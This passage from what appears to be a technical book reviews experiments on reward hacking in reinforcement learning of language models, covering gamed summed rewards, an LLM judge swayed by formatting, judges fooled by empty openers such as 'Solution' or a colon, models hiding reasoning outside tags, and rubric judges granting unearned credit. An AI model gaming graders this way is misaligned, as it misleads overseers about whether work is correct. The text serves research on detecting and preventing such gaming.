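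Verma blames the summed reward. The score and the accuracy clearly diverged, but the cause is less clear. The text describes an agent that searched a lot to collect points, but the log shows about one query per question. Another chapter attributes the same figures to the F1 reward. F1 also gives partial credit to a wordy answer that contains the right words, while exact match gives none, so some of the gap may come from wordier answers.

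### The correctness gate in practice

The remedy was to multiply the other four parts by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. If a response earns 0.5 from the other four parts together, the two rewards compare as follows:

| F1 | Gate | Summed reward | Gated reward |
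|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

The agent now gets no reward for good habits when its answer is wrong, which removes the incentive described in the reward arithmetic. But the gate also cancels the penalties, so an agent that answers wrongly after ten repeated searches and a malformed call receives no penalty. For web agents, Verma later recommends always applying penalties for malformed calls, unsafe actions and loops, and making only extras such as efficiency depend on success. The search agent's ablations did not test that rule.

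They did test these changes to the reward and the training method:

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 only | Searched excessively and collapsed; stopped at about step 600 |
| Plain sum, no gate | Kept training, but did worse |
| Constant in place of the gate | Worst of the four |
| Gate, but without Clip-Cov, a method for keeping outputs varied | Erratic, and worse on questions that need several searches |

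The F1-only run collapsed even though it had no reward for habits that the agent could game, while the plain-sum run did not collapse. The extra parts of the reward therefore seem to have helped prevent collapse, even while the agent was exploiting them. The runs in the second and third rows both used a plain sum, because multiplying the extra parts by a constant only changes their weights. The difference between those two runs must therefore come from the weights or from chance.

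Verma reports these outcomes without accuracy figures and says which tests did not finish. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, the one without the cost penalty stopped at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty had not started. Four further runs normalized each part of the reward separately, as GDPO does. None beat the gated reward, although one crashed and another ran out of memory. Verma thinks that normalizing diluted the signal from correctness. This is plausible because equal weights across five parts would give correctness a fifth of the total, compared with half in NVIDIA's experiments with two rewards.

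It is unknown how much the gate improved accuracy, because the best gated checkpoint's scores varied widely between evaluations. It scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from the trivia test TriviaQA, but 55.6% and 44.0% in two later evaluations on 500 questions each. Its average over all tests was 30.8% in one of those later evaluations and 23.1% in the other, and Verma has not found the cause. That 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy that revealed the problem.

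The book's general advice goes beyond what these runs show. Verma tells readers to gate every secondary reward, log each part of the reward for each response, and hold off on gating while nearly all answers are wrong. The advice to delay gating follows from the reward arithmetic alone, but the advice to gate every secondary reward rests mainly on the search agent case.

### A judge misled by headings

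A language model used as a judge can end up rewarding form even when nobody wrote a format reward. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 GRPO runs, one for each pairing of four models with four task mixes. In 12 of them, GPT-4o supplied some or all of the reward by comparing answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset with reference answers. One of these 12 runs trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. GPT-4o also graded this model on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions not used in training, and soon after about step 400 the share of answers it marked correct jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

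Su then checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. In a sample of 150 from the end of training, GPT-4o had marked 47 correct (31.3%). Only 10 of the 150 (6.7%) passed Su's check, and about 7 of those were among the 47, so roughly 85% of the answers GPT-4o accepted were wrong by this check. The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the "correct" answers, but its table shows a share of all answers. The untrained model's answers passed 8.0% of the time, so training had not taught the model more facts. The post does not explain why GPT-4o accepted only 31.3% of the sample when the training curve had reached 95%.

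To rule out noise, Su ran the judge on the same answers five times, and it accepted between 32% and 34% each time. The answers did look unusual. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%.

In the main test, GPT-4o added headings and bullets to existing answers without changing their content, and the answers were judged again. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. The model that had gamed the judge lost 4 points on HotpotQA, as expected if it already wrote in the style the judge favored, but it gained 10 points on SimpleQA, almost as much as the others. When a newer OpenAI model did the reformatting, the gaming model's score fell slightly on both benchmarks, while the other models gained even more than they had with GPT-4o.

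This is fairly strong evidence that formatting swayed the judge, but GPT-4o may have corrected some answers while reformatting them, and Su does not report how many contained the reference afterwards. Removing the learned style from the gamed answers would be a more direct test. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a similar test on process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. GRPO had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. Accuracy peaked at 3–4% with one of the two reward models and fell to zero with the other, so the remaining 57% did not reflect a gain in correct mathematics either.

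Su replaced the judge's long grading prompt, which was full of worked examples, with a five-line instruction to check only whether the answer means the same as the reference. The problem has not recurred in any later run, whatever the model, data or prompt. The new prompt may be the reason, but the post doesn't report repeating the original run with the old prompt. The behavior was also rare. If it occurs in one run out of 12, 24 runs in a row would avoid it by chance about one time in eight.

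### Judges that accept an empty response

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which the judge accepted responses that contained no answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. It was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked correct even though it had the reference answer.

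The researchers then tried ten such strings, including a colon and a single blank space, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. These are some of the rates at which the judges wrongly accepted them:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
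| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 empty openers marked wrong | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row is one of the judges that Zhao and colleagues built as a remedy. They added training examples made by cutting solutions down to their first sentence. Most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came from ordinary training as a grader, and training on the empty openers removed most of the remaining errors. The new judge agreed with human graders about as well as the one trained without the openers. However, the test used a fixed list of strings, and a model in training can find others.

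A simpler change was to leave the question out of the judge's prompt, which then contained only the response and the reference. For Qwen2.5-72B, wrong acceptances fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition problems. They fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning, where the answer is often unclear without the question. Having the judge reason first and vote over five attempts was unreliable. With Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics, it raised the error rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

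### Medical answers with misplaced reasoning

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The model had to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer letter in another. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer in this format, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for breaking the format.

Zhang and colleagues used the model's outputs to divide training into six stages. Once the model had learned the format, it began stating the answer at the start of its reasoning and cutting the rest short. Later it wrote its reasoning before the opening tag and left only the conclusion inside. In the last stage the reasoning moved back between the tags, though some responses still took shortcuts. When the researchers penalized early answers, the model worded them differently. Penalizing wrong answers made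 the shortcuts more common and slightly lowered accuracy.

Unlike the search agent, this model learned to answer better. It matched ordinary supervised training on the exam questions and beat it by about 8 points on health questions from another test. But it gamed the requirement to reason between the tags. A correctness gate cannot prevent that, because a correct answer passes whether or not any reasoning came before it. Of the two shortcuts, starting with the answer is more serious, because it may leave no reasoning to inspect. When the model reasons outside the tags, a person can still read the reasoning, and only software that relies on the tags will miss it.

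Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to stop both shortcuts with two penalties. One applies if the text between the reasoning tags is too similar in meaning to phrases such as "the correct answer is", and has a weight of 0.5. The other, with a weight of 0.3, applies if too many words come before the opening tag. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from each of two sets. The share of responses with a violation was:

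| Model and test | Untrained | Fine-tuned, no penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, exam questions | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, other health questions | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2, exam questions | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2, other health questions | 30% | 32% | 36% |

With the penalties, Qwen's accuracy on the exam questions was 40%, compared with 34% for the fine-tuned version. Llama's accuracy on the other health questions was 15% with the penalties, compared with 20% for its fine-tuned version. With only 200 questions, either difference could be due to chance.

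The study measured violations with the same kind of detector it used for the penalties, so its rates would miss a shortcut worded in a new way. In a separate check, the penalties cut violations from 13% to 2%, but nearly all of the violations were text before the tag. Even without the penalties, the detector found early answers in at most 1% of responses. The study therefore gives some evidence that a penalty can move reasoning back inside its tags, at least for Qwen, but almost none that it can stop a model from giving the answer first. Human raters strongly preferred the penalized Llama's responses to the untrained model's, but fine-tuning alone might explain that preference.

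*TRACE* (2026) also describes preliminary runs that rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the structure of its reasoning, such as including a claim, evidence and suitable hedging. The model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. When the runs also controlled length, the model produced well-structured arguments that had nothing to do with the facts. Adding a reward for accuracy reduced both problems.

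### Signs that recur

The clearest warning sign of gaming is a reward that rises while a separate measure of correctness falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reproduced this pattern in all five runs of a small experiment with a flawed grader. On average, the grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while true correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Plotting each part of the reward separately also shows which part is raising the total, as it would have for the search agent.

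The reward and test score curves do not separate if one judge supplies both scores. In Su's run, they rose together because GPT-4o graded both, and a plain text search for the reference answer exposed the problem. A second language model may be a less useful check. When Tarek and Beheshti had two models grade the same responses, the models' scores for following the format had a correlation of only 0.02.

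A sudden change in response length is another reason to inspect the responses. They became much shorter in the run by Zhao and colleagues and longer in Su's. In the medical runs, where accuracy improved along with the reward, someone had to read the responses to notice that the reasoning was missing or misplaced. Nobody can read them all, so Verma logs each response with its queries, reward components and any parsing errors, which makes it easier to choose which to read.

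### How common such failures are

Of these reports, only Su's sweep gives a rate, one run in 12. The five-out-of-five result in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* is not comparable, because more than half of the answers the grader accepted were already wrong before reinforcement learning began. Most of the trained models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the cases rest on one or two runs. Verma estimates that confirming a 5-point difference between two rewards would take about 16 runs of each.

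People also write up failures because they are striking. FrameThinker reported the model's guessing because it ruined a run. The trillion-parameter Ring-Zero trained well with an equally generous format reward, but ordinary runs like that seldom get their own reports.

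## Training experiments with a checklist as the reward

In most of those cases, the judge compared a response with a reference answer. Many questions, such as what to do about a child's fever, have no single reference answer. For these, developers can give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the available weight that the response earns:

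reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a rubric for responding to a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria whose weights add up to 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, and describing whiplash has a weight of 7. Stating that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8, so a response gets 3.4% of the reward for repeating what the patient said. Some rubrics also subtract points for listed faults.

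Some criteria are effectively format rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires two medical synonyms to appear at least twice each, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Both criteria come from RubricHub, a large set of automatically generated rubrics that several of the studies below use for training. Most of these studies test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Language models, not clinicians, did nearly all the grading.

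### The case for checklist rewards

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues argued for this approach in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (2025). They extracted a checklist from each user instruction, scored responses on each item with a language model or a small program, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined scores. Of the methods they compared, only this one improved the model on all five tests. The model's rate of meeting every constraint on FollowBench rose by 4 points, its InFoBench score by 6 points, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, by 3 points.

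These tests suit the method. If a user asks for three short paragraphs that mention a deadline and avoid jargon, the instruction is already a checklist, and a response that meets every item gives the user most of what they need. A worried patient's question doesn't list what a good answer would contain, so someone else has to guess in advance.

### Judges that give credit too easily

A rubric reward can fail because the judge marks criteria as met when they are not, or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment to separate these faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models not used in training then graded the same responses against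 the same criteria. On the untrained model's medical responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

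These are shares of new credits, not of all criteria. Some of the rise may be unavoidable, because once a model has learned to meet the criteria it can, the remaining credits are mostly doubtful. But the panel's score also stopped improving. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training, the panel's score rose from 25% to 38% by step 250 and slipped to 36% by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, this model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Each result comes from a single run, but two larger models trained with GPT-4o-mini showed the same rise in wrong credits.

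The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits and found three kinds of error in roughly equal shares:

- The criterion has several parts, and the response meets only some of them (36%).
- The response never states the required point, but the judge infers it (35%).
- The response says something related, or is merely on the right topic (29%).

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions, but it would have looked adequate in an ordinary test. On responses labeled by medical experts, it scored 76.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members. Those responses came from GPT-4 models that had not been trained to score well with GPT-4o-mini.

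*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested one of these errors directly. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this depends on region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To measure how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 training responses that had received credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted the content the criterion required and left the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference, assuming GPT-5.5 removed all of it.

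Such errors can reverse the effect of training on a response. Suppose four responses score 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the first score includes 0.1 for a criterion the response did not meet. GRPO makes that response more likely because its score is above the average of 0.55. If graded correctly, it would score 0.5, below the new average of 0.525, and GRPO would make it less likely.

In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion, and only the lowest counts. The scores measure whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. They also revise and reweight the rubric during training and add a separate reward based on multiple-choice questions that a small model answers from the response alone. On PubMedQA, where a reference answer replaces the judge, Qwen3-4B scored 78.4% with the full method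 and 72.4% with ordinary GRPO. However, a variant of GRPO without these changes reached 76.6%, and each figure comes from one run. Removing only the evidence checks lowered the score on the harder part of HealthBench by 1.2 points. The training results are therefore weaker evidence that the method works than the deletion test is that the problem exists.

Another option is to let a program judge the criteria wherever possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. For criteria with a definite answer, a language model only extracts the value from the response, without seeing the reference answer, and a program compares that value with the reference. On test responses that contained reasoning but no final answer, this setup wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time, compared with 15.1% without the program.

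### A good judge with an incomplete checklist

Better judging did not remove the second fault. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel judges preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

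On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses nearly tripled in length. The prompt for judging without a rubric may have contributed to the result, because it instructed the judges to score a long list with several errors lower than a short accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it is in effect another criterion, and the training rubrics largely lacked it.

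About 90% of the weight in those rubrics was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model improved most on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. As responses to a question met more of the criteria for included content, they also made more claims and more false claims, though the proportion of false claims did not increase.

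HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced and put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. On its questions, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in only 57% of the decided comparisons. This fits the explanation that the missing penalties matter, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

The two faults resemble Bromley and Powell's two forms of decoupling. A lenient judge produces something like policy–practice decoupling, and a good judge with a poor rubric produces something like means–ends decoupling.

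### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the addition. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics in the usual way, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

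One test message reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the emergency referral in a long answer.

A small invented rubric for this message shows how a sum allows this. It has eight criteria worth 1 point each:

- Urgency: give advice according to the baby's age, and send a baby under three months to a doctor at once.
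- Home care: mention fluids, light clothing and a safe dose of medicine.
- Background: explain the causes, how to take a temperature and how long fevers last.

With grouping, a response earns the combined weight of a set of criteria if it meets all of them, and nothing for that set otherwise. Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule, similar to a gated format reward, that sets the whole reward to zero if the response fails any criterion marked as essential. Here both urgency criteria are essential.

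| Response | Sum | Grouped | Essential criteria as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: both urgency criteria and nothing else | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Long: age, two points of home care, two of background | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer: everything except sending the baby to a doctor | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0 |
| All eight criteria | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the sum, both long responses score higher than the short one, even though only the short one tells the parent of a newborn to see a doctor. Grouping removes the reward for the scattered points in the second row but does not help in the third, where two complete sets still outweigh the missing referral. Only the gate ranks the short response first. Yu and colleagues' full method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 tests than rewarding correct answers alone, but it changed several things at once, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

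With grouping, the expected reward also rises most when the model improves on the criterion it usually fails, as long as it usually meets the others in the set. Suppose the model gives advice by age 90% of the time but sends young babies to a doctor only 20% of the time, and the two are independent. Under the sum, a 10-point improvement in either adds 0.0125 to the expected reward. Under grouping, the same improvement adds 0.0225 for the referral and only 0.005 for the advice by age.

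### Testing the reward before training

The incentive can be measured without training anything. The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
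| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The proposed method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five sets and rewrite each set as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole set fail, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. The judge then gives one verdict per set.

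With the summed reward, adding an item's name to an answer raised the score about eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. Grouping removed the reward for naming, and the failure clauses penalized the needless test. But deleting the key advice didn't lower any of the three rewards much, perhaps because many of the original answers already failed that part of the rubric.

The car accident rubric shows another weakness. ProRubric gives the set on possible diagnoses a weight of 118 and the set on emergency care only 59, because it adds up the original weights and the rubric covered diagnoses in more detail. Omitting the advice not to eat or drink also triggers the failure clause for emergency care, so a response that sends the patient to the hospital but leaves out this advice gets no credit for the set.

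### What grouping recovers

The researchers then trained the model with each reward and several variants. The scores below are averages over three runs, apart from those of the untrained model:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria given triple weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
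| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each set | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric recovers 38% and remains 17 points below the untrained model. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one overall score works just as well, as does giving partial credit. The problem therefore seems to be rewarding each criterion separately, and requiring every criterion in a set is only one way to avoid that.

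Length alone does not explain the loss of appropriateness. Halving the limit made responses 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. The shortened responses averaged 6,800 characters, still more than twice the length of the untrained model's, but ProRubric's responses were more appropriate even though they were longer, at 9,800 characters.

With the sum as the reward, a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage then rose by less than 2 points. ProRubric with a milder penalty did better, scoring 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. Stopping training early would not have prevented the sum's drop in appropriateness, which fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps in a repeat of the experiment.

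The size of the loss depends on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores above, but 8 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores to all three models, with 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the sum and 20.3 for ProRubric. With all three judges, training on the sum lowered the model's score and grouping helped. On HealthBench's physician-labeled responses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65), but no physician graded the trained models' answers.

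Two further results suggest that summing the scores is not the only cause. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric: that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. When scores were summed, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, it raised appropriateness to 43.1. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the new criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure. But the results support Mahmoud and colleagues' view that rubrics leave out important things, and suggest that it is worth changing both the rubrics and how their scores are combined.

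The other result comes from supervised training on a published set of responses, each chosen from six candidates because it had the highest rubric score. That model reached 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on HealthBench as a whole, though it did worse on a medical exam. A rubric can evidently help choose among six finished responses without causing the damage it does when a model is trained against it for hundreds of steps. The responses may also have been better than any the small model could write.

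### Where checklist training did better

The same researchers trained a separate model for each of four kinds of task. They graded all the models on four general criteria: answering the main request first, fitting the user's situation, leaving out what does not help, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Task | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward under the sum for naming an item |
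|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

Writing improved even with the sum as the reward. The score on WritingBench, a test with criteria for each task, rose from 49.2 to 64.6. Judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's writing in at most 1.4% of decided comparisons.

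The model's decline on these criteria was largest in medicine, where naming an item earned the most. But credit for naming does not explain the decline in science, where naming earned nothing. In science, the sum rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for. It did so in writing too, where the model improved, so that improvement remains unexplained.

Whether extra material is a fault also depends on the reader. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained one in about 90% of those it decided. On ResearchQA, a test of questions about research literature, the sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. Someone who wants a survey of all the methods in a field may well prefer the longer answer.

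### Hiding criteria at random

Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across rubrics. A tidy bulleted summary can satisfy them on every question, much as the shared wrong answer earned reward everywhere in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. Yang and colleagues therefore drop a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick earns reward every time. They score all responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

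They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade separate test questions every 20 steps. With the full rubric, the largest medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score went on rising to 72%. The stronger judge's average scores late in training, over steps 400 to 600, were:

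| Model and test | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none in the one setting where the researchers tried it. The gains in science are fairly large, but those in medicine may be mostly chance. A second run of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% of the criteria hidden averaged 23.1%, which eliminates the 3-point gain in the table. Nearly every other figure comes from one run.

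Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so hiding one version leaves the others in place. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 4-billion-parameter medical model again gained the most, but an earlier pair of runs showed a loss of 1.1 points.

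Hiding criteria slows the decline after the peak but barely changes the peak. With the full rubric, the largest science model peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the average late in training when half the criteria were hidden. A developer who can use the stronger judge would gain more by stopping training at the peak than by hiding criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that can be computed with only the model being trained. They have the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those responses drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns to write what the rubrics require. In all four of their main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The panel gave the untrained medical model 75% when the rubric was in its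 prompt and 25% when it wasn't. Training with GPT-4o-mini raised the score without the rubric to at most 38%. The model could therefore already write most of what the rubrics required, and much of what it had to learn was what a rubric was likely to contain.

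## Training experiments on admitting uncertainty

According to the reward arithmetic, a format reward encourages guessing if "I don't know" does not count as correctly formatted. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without a format reward and count how often it abstains, but none of the experiments below does this. Most vary the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and leave the format rules unchanged. They show how strongly abstention responds to rewards in general, but the effect of a format reward alone has to be inferred.

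### The closest test of a format reward

The study that comes closest is *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, in which Qwen3-4B learned to disprove false mathematical statements. The researchers made these by removing a condition from a theorem. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime, but without "greater than 2" the claim is false, and the number 2 is a counterexample. The model could offer a counterexample, which a program checked, or give up by writing NONE. After supervised training on examples, the researchers compared two rewards:

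| Response | Detailed reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| Meets the remaining conditions but does not refute the claim | 0.35 | 0 |
| Readable but meets no condition | 0.10 | 0 |
| NONE | −0.20 | 0 |

Both rewards also subtracted a point for a counterexample that the program could not read. Over four runs each, the two versions found valid counterexamples about equally often (49% with the detailed reward, 46% with the simple one). The researchers then used the same style of prompt to give them 347 true theorems, for which the right response is NONE. The version with the simple reward correctly answered NONE for 66% of them, and the one with the detailed reward did so for 33%.

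The detailed reward includes 0.10 for good form, but NONE also receives this, so it cannot explain the difference. A useless but readable counterexample scores 0.30 more than NONE, which equals the penalty for giving up. The researchers attribute the difference to partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, but this adds at most 0.25, and they did not test it separately from the penalty. With the simple reward, a wrong counterexample and NONE score the same, so NONE has an advantage only if the counterexample might be unreadable. About 18% of the model's responses were unreadable after the supervised training, so a penalty for bad form may have encouraged abstention.

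The 33-point gap also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the simple reward led by only 4 points on average and trailed in one of the four runs.

### Grading that favors guessing

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. Che, Yuan and colleagues summarize the proposed remedy in *Abstention as an Action* (2026) as penalizing errors, giving abstentions partial or zero credit, and telling the model the stakes.

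One reply, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), finds that none of the four benchmarks it examines gives any credit for declining to answer. It argues that changing a benchmark's scoring affects training only if developers also train on that benchmark, as they do with GSM8K.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems and measured how often they refused to answer questions that have no answer. After ordinary training with a correctness reward, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. The other models' refusal rates fell too.

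They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these from ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a number or making a condition vague. The model earned the point on an unanswerable problem only if it refused to answer. The table compares models trained with and without these problems. SelfAware consists of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

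| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model hardly learned to refuse mathematics problems until unanswerable ones made up 30% of its training, yet it lost 10 points on AMC, so some of the losses on that 40-question test may be chance. Raising the share of unanswerable problems to 50% did clearer harm, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%. Faulty training problems may have contributed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

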